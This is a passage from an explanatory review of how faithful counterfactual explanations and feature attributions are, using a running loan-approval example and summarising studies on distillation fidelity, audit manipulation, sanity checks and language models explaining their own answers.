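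However, the students without counterfactuals had to learn from the examples that were the worst in the first experiment. With 128 examples, half of them counterfactuals, the T5 students scored 68, below the 72 to 73 that students reached in the first experiment with 100 ordinary examples further from the boundary. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but it is quite possible that choosing easier examples would have helped more than adding counterfactuals.

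### How closely students match their teachers

The α + ε bound assumes that the student matches the teacher exactly on its training examples. Stanton and colleagues tested whether this happens in the most favourable case, where student and teacher have the same architecture. A perfect match is then possible, because the student could learn the teacher's own weights.

With a small network and handwritten digits, a student trained on enough images agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test digits. With the larger ResNet-56 network and photographs in 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after 50,000 synthetic images were added to the training data. For teachers made up of five networks, the best of many ways to vary the training images gave 86% agreement.

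Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they were trained on, so a lack of the right examples is probably not the only reason they differed. Adding more varied training images lowered agreement on those images while slightly raising it on new ones. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

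Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5% or more, the student reached almost 100% agreement. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement. So the main obstacle was finding good weights, and the only thing that removed it was starting close to the teacher's final weights, which an outside auditor would not have.

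Part of the agreement Stanton and colleagues found had little to do with distillation, since any two accurate models agree on the cases both get right. They checked for this with students trained by a different teacher, which often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as that teacher's own student did. A fidelity of 80% therefore means little without knowing what another teacher's student would have scored.

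A more accurate student is not necessarily more faithful to its teacher. Some of the ResNet-56 students were more accurate than their teacher, which would be impossible if they had copied it perfectly. With more training data, fidelity rose and accuracy fell.

These were image classifiers and small text models from 2021. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a link between fidelity and performance in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest model's score on mathematical problems by about ten points and hardly helped the largest. The students' performance was significantly correlated with how often their answers matched the teacher's on only two of 14 mathematical and commonsense tasks, and both correlations were negative. "Performance" here probably means the gain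 from distillation, as it does where the paper relates performance to model size.

The paper uses "fidelity" differently, to mean how closely the wording of the student's written reasoning matches the teacher's. This similarity did not correlate significantly with performance on any task. A student can apparently learn to solve more problems from a teacher without solving them the way the teacher does. However, the correlations pool students of different sizes, so they don't show whether a particular student would improve if it matched its teacher better.

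### What high fidelity leaves open

High fidelity on a random sample of applicants is good evidence that the student will predict the teacher's decisions for other applicants from the same population, but much weaker evidence that the two models use the same features.

Suppose every past applicant to the bank, like the one at (4, 2), has a credit history in years equal to half their income in tens of thousands, so others might be at (5, 2.5) or (6, 3). A student that computes 2·x1 − 10 and ignores credit history gets exactly the bank's score for all of them, so its fidelity is 100% and its distillation loss is as low as possible. A feature attribution computed on this student would give credit history a score of zero. But the student would approve an applicant at (8, 0), whom the bank would refuse, and refuse one at (4, 3), whom the bank would approve.

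The applicants in this example all lie on one line, so their scores don't determine the formula, however many applicants there are. The counterfactual (4, 3) lies off the line, and if the student also has to match the bank's score there, the only linear formula that fits is the bank's. Counterfactuals can therefore be useful even when they aren't especially close to the boundary, because they separate features that usually occur together.

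Ojha and colleagues found a similar gap in neural networks. Their teacher had learned to read plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The students were trained only on plain digits. To compare two models' decision boundaries, the researchers picked three images at random, took the plane through them in the space of all images, and measured how far the models' predictions overlapped on that plane, with 1 meaning complete overlap.

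| Digits | Student without a teacher | Student trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.47 | 0.59 |

On plain digits, even the student trained without a teacher looked much like the teacher, so the two students were hard to tell apart on familiar data. On the other versions, distillation had a clear effect, but the distilled student was still far from the teacher.

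In another experiment, the student did learn from its teacher how to treat a kind of image it had never seen. The teacher had learned to ignore changes in colour, and its answer stayed the same for 92.5% of images when their colours were altered. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher and 82.1% for a distilled student, although neither had trained on altered colours. The distilled student's figure was considerably lower when its teacher had not learned to ignore colour changes, so the student must have learned this from its teacher.

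Weaknesses also carried over in part. Ojha and colleagues altered images to fool a teacher. The images that succeeded also fooled its distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, compared with 44% for a student that had never learned from it. Images designed to fool an unrelated network did not fool distilled students noticeably more often than untaught ones. Distilled students also tended to rely on image regions more like the teacher's than untaught students did. An auditor can't tell from these averages over thousands of images whether a particular student shares a particular feature with its teacher. To find out, the auditor has to change the feature and query both models.

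## When does a counterfactual example mislead?

Even after someone has queried a model on a counterfactual and confirmed that the answer changes, the example can mislead people, for instance about the model's reasons or what they should do next. This sometimes happens because of the method that found the example, and sometimes because the reader infers more than one example can support.

### Many counterfactuals and many equally good models

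In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a simple neural network that recognised over 90% of handwritten digits. They used three methods to turn a 9 into an image the network would classify as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method, which searches for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, returned what looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, returned something much more like a 7. The network classified all three images as 7s with high confidence, so its predictions do not show which image best represents what it has learned.

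When several counterfactuals are true, whoever chooses which one to show has power over the explanation. A bank that would rather not discuss credit history can show the refused applicant (6, 2) and never mention (4, 3). Showing several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, makes this kind of omission harder.

Equally accurate models can also have different counterfactuals for the same input. If every past applicant's credit history in years was again half their income in tens of thousands, the bank could just as well have ended up with the formula 2·x1 − 10. The two formulas lead to different advice for the applicant at (4, 2):

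| Model's formula | Closest counterfactual | Other model's score for it |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2·x2 − 10 | (4.4, 2.8) | −1.2 |
| 2·x1 − 10 | (5, 2) | −1 |

Each counterfactual is true of its own model, but the other model would reject an application with those changes. An applicant is wrong to treat either one as a fact about creditworthiness.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show the same thing with two classifiers of iris flowers, each with 78% accuracy on the test data. The first had a small, isolated square of one class inside the region of another class. The second assigned a class to a corner of the input space far from any training data.

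A developer with several equally accurate models can look for counterfactuals that change every model's answer. In the loan example, the closest such point is (5, 2.5), which also lies on the same line as the past applicants. It is 1.12 away from the applicant, while the closest counterfactual for the bank's actual model is 0.89 away. This advice depends less on which model training happened to produce, but it overstates the change this bank requires.

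### Invisible changes and borrowed realism

The closest counterfactual to a photograph often differs from it by changes too small to see. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual image: it must be realistic, the classifier must also assign the new class to any realistic image very close to it, and the change must run roughly at a right angle to the decision boundary. Checking these conditions directly requires an exact description of what makes an image realistic, so the paper uses indirect tests. One is to retrain the classifier and count how many of the counterfactuals also change the new classifier's answer.

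This should filter out noise that works only on one set of weights. However, a counterfactual that fails the test is still true of the original classifier, and a developer looking for weaknesses would want to see it.

Adding a generative model makes the images realistic but can make it unclear which model a feature comes from. REVISE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. REVISE adjusts the code instead of the pixels until the classifier's answer changes, so it can only return images that the autoencoder can produce. If the resulting 7 has a bar through its stem, the classifier may rely on such bars, or the autoencoder may tend to add them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites research that puts faithfulness to the model ahead of plausibility for this reason.

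Altmeyer and colleagues designed ECCCo to find plausible counterfactuals without a separate generative model. It minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · size of the prediction set

The energy is the negative of the score the classifier gives the desired class before it converts its scores into probabilities. A low energy means the input fits what the classifier has learned about that class. The prediction set contains every label that is credible for the input, judging by the classifier's performance on data held back from training. Penalising large sets steers the search away from inputs the classifier is unsure about.

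To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate inputs from the classifier. They start from random values and repeatedly move towards lower energy, adding some noise at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these generated inputs, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the desired class. The table gives results on Californian house prices for ordinary networks, which had only learned to classify, and joint energy models, which had also learned to generate realistic inputs.

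| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both kinds of model, so a user who saw only those would not notice a difference between the models. ECCCo's were far less plausible for the ordinary networks, which suggests these networks had not learned well what the data look like.

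There are two reasons for caution about the unfaithfulness scores. First, ECCCo minimises the same energy that the researchers use to generate the comparison inputs, so the measure favours it. Even so, for the ordinary network on handwritten digits, ECCCo scored only slightly better than the method of Wachter and colleagues (0.243 against 0.247). Second, a classifier's probabilities do not determine its energy. Adding the same number to the raw scores of all classes changes the energy but not the probabilities, and this number can vary from input to input. Two classifiers could therefore give the same probabilities for every input while ECCCo finds different counterfactuals for them.

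Researchers can also change the model so that its faithful counterfactuals become more plausible. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while the model is still learning. The training lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of the counterfactuals, until the two are hard to tell apart. It also teaches the model to ignore tiny changes by using unfinished counterfactuals, which are still very close to the original input.

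Compared with conventional training, this method reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples by 10% to 11% on three datasets about credit and house prices. It made no significant difference on census data, possibly because many of the features are categorical, which made it hard to generate enough counterfactuals during training. The method can't help someone explain a model that is already in use.

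### Regions without training data

A model gives an answer for every input, including those unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a quirk of training led the bank's model to approve applicants with about two years of credit history and an income between 41,000 and 42,000, although no past borrower fit that description. The closest counterfactual for the applicant at (4, 2) would then be (4.1, 2), only 1,000 more in income. This counterfactual would be true of the model, but an applicant who raised their income to 43,000 would be refused again, and the bank has no evidence that applicants in the approved range repay their loans.

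Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. The point (4.1, 2) is not justified, because every path out of the pocket crosses the boundary. They test for such pockets around an input as follows:

1. Find the nearest training example of another class that the model classifies correctly. Its distance from the input is the search radius.
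2. Sample many points within that radius and keep those that the model puts in the same class as this example.
3. Link points that are close together. Those in the same group as the training example are justified.
4. Widen the search to see whether the remaining groups connect to training examples further away.

In one test on artificial data, a random forest with three decision trees was right on 98% of held-out cases but had an unjustified pocket right next to the input the researchers examined. Laugel and colleagues found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most existing search methods they tested did not distinguish them from justified ones. The sampling test is meant for data with few features, and it can miss a small pocket if it samples too few points.

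The simplest way to guarantee a justified counterfactual is to use a correctly classified training example, which justifies itself. *Ijuice* (Kuratomi et al., 2024) proposes a search that guarantees a related property for constructed counterfactuals. The paper reports that these counterfactuals are about as close to the original input as those from leading methods, and change about as few features.

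A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. In the original loan model, the approved applicants form one connected region, so a single correctly approved borrower justifies every counterfactual in that region, including (12, −1), which has a credit history of minus one year.

Whether an unjustified counterfactual misleads also depends on who reads it. A doctor who takes it as medical knowledge could make a dangerous mistake, but a developer may be glad to have found a fault in the model.

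### Models built to pass an audit

Auditors can use counterfactuals to check whether a model treats groups equally. If refused women have to change much more than refused men to get a loan, the model may be discriminating. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a dishonest bank could train a model to pass this check while still letting a group it favours get loans with smaller changes.

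In one example, an auditor uses a standard search to look for changes that would get refused applicants a loan, and finds that men and women need changes of similar size. But if the bank adds half a year to a man's age before the search starts, it finds a much smaller change that would get him the loan.

The trick exploits the fact that a step-by-step search can get stuck far from the closest counterfactual. The bank trains its model in two stages:

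1. It looks for a small shift, such as the half year, that gets refused members of the favoured group approved, while keeping the model accurate.
2. It holds the shift fixed and adjusts the model so that searches from the real inputs end equally far away for both groups, while searches from the shifted inputs end close by.

Slack and colleagues tried this on data about loans and violent crime, using four search methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method. With the shift, the favoured group's counterfactuals were 2 to 20 times closer, and the models lost no accuracy.

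The counterfactuals the auditor sees do change the model's answer, but they are not the closest ones that would. Slack and colleagues found that the search becomes harder to manipulate if it starts from a slightly random point, may change fewer features, or runs on a simpler model. In the two-feature loan model, for instance, the search ends at the same point wherever it starts, so manipulation cannot hide a closer counterfactual. An auditor could also query inputs very close to the refused men, because training pushes the model to approve the shifted inputs. This gets harder as the number of features grows.

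*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that feature attributions can be manipulated too, so switching to them would not solve the problem.

### Advice that fails in practice

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, which a person often cannot do. Suppose the refused applicant is told that (6, 2) would have been approved and sets out to earn 20,000 more. If the raise takes several years, their credit history grows in the meantime, and they qualify without it after one year, at (4, 3). But if the better-paid job is in another country, where their credit history starts from zero, they end up at (6, 0). This scores −4, lower than the −2 they started with, even though they now earn the extra 20,000.

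Predicting such effects requires knowing how the features influence each other. The ECCCo paper by Altmeyer and colleagues cites work by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) that assumes a known causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. With this graph, one can work out how an action would change all of the applicant's features and then query the model on the result. The bank's model cannot supply the graph because it only maps features to decisions. If the graph is wrong, the advice may be wrong too, even though the model's answer to the query is correct.

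Some features, such as age, can't be changed. A search for counterfactuals can hold them fixed, but the model may depend on them so heavily that the other features have to change a lot. *Counterfactual Training* tries to make models less sensitive to these fixed features. When it compares counterfactuals with real examples during training, it ignores differences in the fixed features, so the model has to rely on the others to tell the two apart.

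With age protected, the distance to a counterfactual fell by 66% on the Give Me Some Credit dataset and by 44% on house prices, but rose by 18% on credit-card default data. The 66% drop is hard to interpret because the attribution for age rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on the same dataset. Applicants needed smaller changes even though the model had apparently become more sensitive to age. The paper's proof that the method lowers this sensitivity covers only linear models, under assumptions about the data that real datasets may not meet.

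A counterfactual that was valid when given can also become invalid if the provider updates its model, as Slack and colleagues note. If the bank raises its threshold from 10 to 11 while the applicant builds up another year of credit history, (4, 3) scores −1 and the bank refuses again. A recommendation of 3.5 years would still have been enough after the update, but without the update the applicant would have waited six months longer than necessary. Alternatively, the bank could promise to honour its counterfactuals for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant from any change to the model during that time.

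### Reading too much into one example

An applicant who receives (4, 3) may conclude that credit history matters most to the bank, or that income is irrelevant. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people make this kind of mistake. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning, saw explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease from seven features, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). In one counterfactual, the model would have classed a person with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30 as low risk.

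Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement about the counterfactual was that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven factors. Only 39% recognised that they could not infer this, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The other explanations misled even more people. These were a chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot of the model's answers as two features vary, and the model's structure.

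The second statement was about something the explanation did convey. For the counterfactual, 53% of participants judged it correctly, compared with 68% for the importance chart and 85% for the plot. Some of the mistakes may be reasonable. One statement was that the result would also have changed if only the BMI had fallen to 30. The researchers counted this as false, which follows if the counterfactual is the smallest change that works. But someone who knows only that the model's answer changed cannot rule the statement out, so "impossible to infer" would be the right response.

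Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance, so that people don't have to guess. They did not test such pairings. Their questions about unstated information covered only the influence of features, so the study doesn't show how often people wrongly extend a counterfactual to other inputs.

People may also misread a counterfactual because they would have made a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of four algorithms with edits by 42 computer science students, who changed 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had got wrong to help it label them correctly. The students, even the half told to make the smallest possible change, changed the images significantly more than three of the algorithms did, including the method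 of Wachter and colleagues. The fourth, REVISE, made changes as large as the students' or larger, depending on the distance measure.

The students tended to draw a typical digit of the correct class. In a pilot study with five people and simple drawings, the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom. Participants corrected the drawing by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels.

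Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble prototypes, but the students in the experiment did not have to choose between explanations or learn from them. They also could not know where the classifier's decision boundary was, and a clear, typical digit is a sensible choice for someone who wants to be sure of the correct label. The results do suggest a likely misunderstanding. A person who expects a counterfactual 5 to be a typical 5 may think an algorithm's barely altered 3 shows what the classifier treats as a typical 5, when it only shows where the classifier stops labelling the image a 3.

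### Language models explaining their own answers

A language model that writes a counterfactual for its own answer may not have searched for one. The seven models that Mayne and colleagues tested usually changed the input more than necessary or, when asked for the smallest change, too little to change the answer. They were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3.

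The table shows how far o3's successful counterfactuals were beyond the closest one, as a share of the largest possible distance between two inputs.

| Task | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% |
| House prices | 42% | 1% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% |

All of o3's counterfactuals in the first column changed its answer, but only about 40% of those in the second did. For Llama 3.3 on house prices, the share fell from 100% to 15%. When asked for the smallest change, the models gave a closest counterfactual 15% of the time across all tasks, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

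Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Difficulty measuring distance can't be the whole explanation, because o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates when tested on that alone. The models without extended reasoning picked the nearest only 58% to 72% of the time, so this difficulty may have contributed to their failures.

A more likely cause is that the models did not consider what they would answer. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before giving its counterfactuals. In these texts, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the changed input, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Instructing it to make such predictions raised the share of its counterfactuals that changed the answer only from 21% to 23%, and the predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that the usual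 training methods do not reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

The oversized counterfactuals are still useful to someone who can query the model. If a language model prices a small house below $1.5 million and gives the largest house allowed as its counterfactual, the boundary lies between the two. The user can repeatedly halve the gap, as with the loan applicant's income, to find two very similar houses on opposite sides of the boundary. A closer counterfactual may exist in another direction, but this one is based on the model's actual answers rather than its prediction of them.

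## Which is more faithful, a counterfactual example or a feature attribution?

A counterfactual such as (4, 3) is a claim about the model's answers to two inputs, and one query can check it. A feature attribution is a claim about the result of a calculation. If SHAP gives income −1 and credit history −2, it means the applicant scores 3 less than the average applicant and Shapley's rule divides the difference this way. Checking these numbers exactly requires scoring every mixture of the applicant's values and the reference values. That takes four inputs for two features but over a million for 20, so in practice software estimates the attributions from a sample.

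Both claims can be true of the same model. Attributions mostly mislead people who use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed, which is a different question.

### An attribution of zero

Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with a customer at (4, 4), who has the same income and two more years of credit history. The customer scores 2 and the applicant scores −2. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute the whole difference of −4 to credit history and 0 to income. Yet an extra 20,000 of income would move the applicant to (6, 2) and reverse the refusal.

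The zero is correct, because income cannot account for a difference between two people who earn the same. But it doesn't mean that income has no effect on the model's output. The gradient for income, which doesn't use a reference input, is still 1.

The sign of an attribution can mislead in the same way. With the average applicant at (5, 3) as the reference, income gets −1 only because this applicant earns less than average, even though more income would raise the score. For a linear model, someone who knows the reference can recover the slope of 1 by dividing the attribution by the applicant's difference in income from the reference. With (4, 4) as the reference, the slope can't be recovered this way because the division is 0/0.

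*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers made this kind of inference. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

### Two banks with the same attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether an attribution shows how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in score from the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

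SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Together, these determine the attributions of any model that is such a sum. Feature j gets

fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference values

The attribution depends on the feature's function at the input and at the reference values, but not on its slope near the input. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and still give the attribution any value by changing the function further away.

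Suppose Bank A uses the original loan model, and Bank B uses the same formula but replaces the income x1 with a different income term. Bank B's term is 8 − x1 for incomes up to 45,000, then rises steeply until it equals Bank A's at 50,000 and above.

| Income | Bank A's income term | Bank B's income term |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 45,000 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 5 |

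Both banks give the applicant at (4, 2) a score of −2 and the average applicant at (5, 3) a score of 1. Every complete and linear attribution method assigns −1 to income and −2 to credit history at both banks. But earning 5,000 more raises the applicant's score by 0.5 at Bank A and lowers it by 0.5 at Bank B.

The general theorem requires the feature to be continuous, with some reference values outside the range of small changes being considered. It also requires the class of possible models to include models like Bank B's, which combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with a few straight pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units usually meet the second condition.

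Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting attributions can reliably tell two behaviours apart, such as a rising and a falling score. For any such rule, the worst success rate on models with the first behaviour plus the worst success rate on models with the second is at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result. Bank B's model is odd, and a rule that fails on it might still work for most models that banks train. The theorem also doesn't apply to small classes of models. For instance, if the user knows that the model is linear, the attributions usually reveal its slopes.

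Attributions can have the wrong sign even for fairly simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models such as f(x) = a·x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1, and the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. Then the attribution is 0.25a − 1, and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

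### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks behave better than the worst case by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, including one about credit approval, and three contained images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's actual response with the response inferred from its attributions.

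One task, recourse, was to determine whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the model's output. A high attribution counted as a prediction that increasing the feature would raise the output. The other task was to determine whether the output was sensitive to a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution far from zero counted as a prediction that it was.

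SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The recourse results are partly due to how the test interprets attributions. In the loan model, a positive attribution for income only means that the applicant earns more than the reference. If half of all applicants earn less than average, the rule "positive means increase it" is right half the time, even though the model is linear and more income always helps. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference set every feature to its minimum instead of its average, since no input is then below the reference. The experiments are stronger evidence against a common way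 of using attributions than against the attributions themselves. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible rule.

### Small changes and repeated queries

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of any sufficiently small change. It is 1 for income at Bank A and −1 at Bank B, so it distinguishes the two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for tiny changes, because they also depend on a reference that may be far away. How small the change must be for the gradient to work depends on the model. At Bank B, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a 5,000 raise but not of a 20,000 raise, which would get the applicant the loan.

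Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. If such a change exists, the output must differ from the original over at least a fifth of the range, so a dozen random queries in that range will find a difference 93% of the time. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers calculate that roughly 20,000 queries will succeed over 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

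A query that finds a difference is conclusive, but if no query finds one, the conclusion depends on the assumed limit on how fast the output can change.

### Which explanations rule out other models

Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. The counterfactual (6, 2) is true of both Bank A and Bank B, so it doesn't distinguish them. The closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance does, since it is (4.4, 2.8) at Bank A and (3.6, 2.8) at Bank B, where a slightly lower income helps.

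In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for tabular data. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the known output for one input. An explanation is informative if it further limits the outputs that the remaining models could give on a random sample of other inputs. Otherwise, the user learns nothing certain from it about how the model behaves on other inputs.

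| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

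The closest counterfactual is informative because the model must give every nearer input the original answer. An ordinary counterfactual shows the model's answer at only one point, and a flexible enough model can give any answers around it. Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the uninformative cases, because a flexible model can satisfy each of any finite number of them by changing its outputs in a tiny region.

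The result for gradients is compatible with that of Bilodeau and colleagues. The gradient accurately predicts the effect of small enough changes, but users don't know how small the changes have to be unless they know how quickly the slope can change.

This standard is strict because it only counts what a user can rule out with certainty. The students in earlier sections learned a lot from ordinary counterfactuals, since real models are usually less erratic than the worst case. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work, but think explanations can still help with debugging and exploring data in the meantime.

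A checked counterfactual is therefore more faithful than a feature attribution in a narrow sense, because it can hardly be wrong and its meaning depends little on the method used to produce it. But the informative claim is that no closer counterfactual exists, and common search methods don't guarantee that.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that feature attributions that score each feature separately cannot represent certain very simple functions, whereas scores for groups of features can. For example, if a bank approves only applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, equal scores for the two don't show that the bank requires both.

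### Sanity checks, retraining and manipulation

An attribution cannot be faithful if it hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the attributions before and after. Attributions that barely change can't help anyone debug what the network has learned. A second test compares the network's attributions with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

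*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. When images contained two objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails with one dataset may therefore work with another.

Attributions can also change when developers retrain a model on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Correlated features cause this instability. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and the next on the second. Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can rank all such features, reflect each model accurately and stay the same after retraining. They recommend averaging attributions over at least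 25 models and reporting ties.

Each ranking may still be faithful to its own model despite this instability. An average over 25 models describes what they have in common, which is useful to a developer, but an applicant wants to know about the one model used to reject them. Retraining can also change counterfactuals, since they too describe a particular model.

Dishonest developers can exploit how some methods query a model. LIME and SHAP run the model on mixtures of feature values, many of which don't resemble real data. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect these artificial inputs and apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real people. Günther and colleagues describe a related weakness. If all real data lie on a diagonal line, SHAP still depends on the model's outputs away from the line, so a developer can change the attributions without changing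 any real decision.

An auditor who queries the model directly is harder to fool if the changed input also looks real. For example, the auditor could take a refused applicant's file, change only the ethnicity and resubmit it. But a model can also be designed to hide the closest counterfactual from a search, as the previous section described.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Counterfactuals can be used to test what an attribution's "important" features do. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define two measures:

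- A feature's value is **necessary** to the extent that changing it alone changes the model's answer.
- It is **sufficient** to the extent that the answer stays the same when everything else changes.

For the refused applicant, both features are necessary, because (4, 3) and (6, 2) each change one feature and reverse the decision. Neither is sufficient. For example, two years of credit history would be sufficient for a refusal only if no income could make up for it, and an income of 6 does.

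One paper argues that counterfactuals focus on necessity, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency. In one of its examples, a model answers "yes" if 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). The first feature has a much larger weight and gets a much higher attribution. But the total is only 0.55, so reducing x2 alone to 0.49 also changes the answer to "no".

They tested the top three features from LIME and SHAP on 200 inputs from each of three income and credit datasets. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only one of these features. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let the search change the others, and compared its success rate with that of an unrestricted search.

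On the German credit data, changing a top feature alone changed the prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing only the features outside the top three changed it almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on two datasets and below 20% on the third. The lender's own loan grade dominated the model on that third dataset, but the search could usually change the prediction without changing the grade.

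The comparison is somewhat unfair to the top features. The German data have 20 features, and a search that can change 17 of them has many more options than a search that can change only one. Higher-ranked features were also generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. Still, the results show that the "most important" feature is not necessarily the one to change, or one that determines the prediction on its own.

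One can also turn counterfactuals into an attribution by generating several and counting how often each feature changes. On the German data, the scores from DiCE's counterfactuals had a correlation of less than 0.25 with those of LIME and SHAP. Two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th came first and second in 98% of cases. Some of this difference arises because DiCE is designed to spread its changes over many features.

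Methods of the same kind disagreed too. For a model that predicts hospital admissions from more than 200 features, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and DiCE ranked the triage information first. Analysts who each saw only one of these explanations could reach very different conclusions.

Attributions can in turn improve counterfactuals. If a search returns (6, 3) for the refused applicant, Shapley values with (6, 3) as the reference give −2 to each feature. The applicant needs only 2 more points, so either change is enough without the other. Lei You's *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses Shapley values to choose which changes to keep. Across four datasets and twelve models, its method achieved the same effect with 26% to 45% of the original changes.

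### Finding a feature the model should ignore

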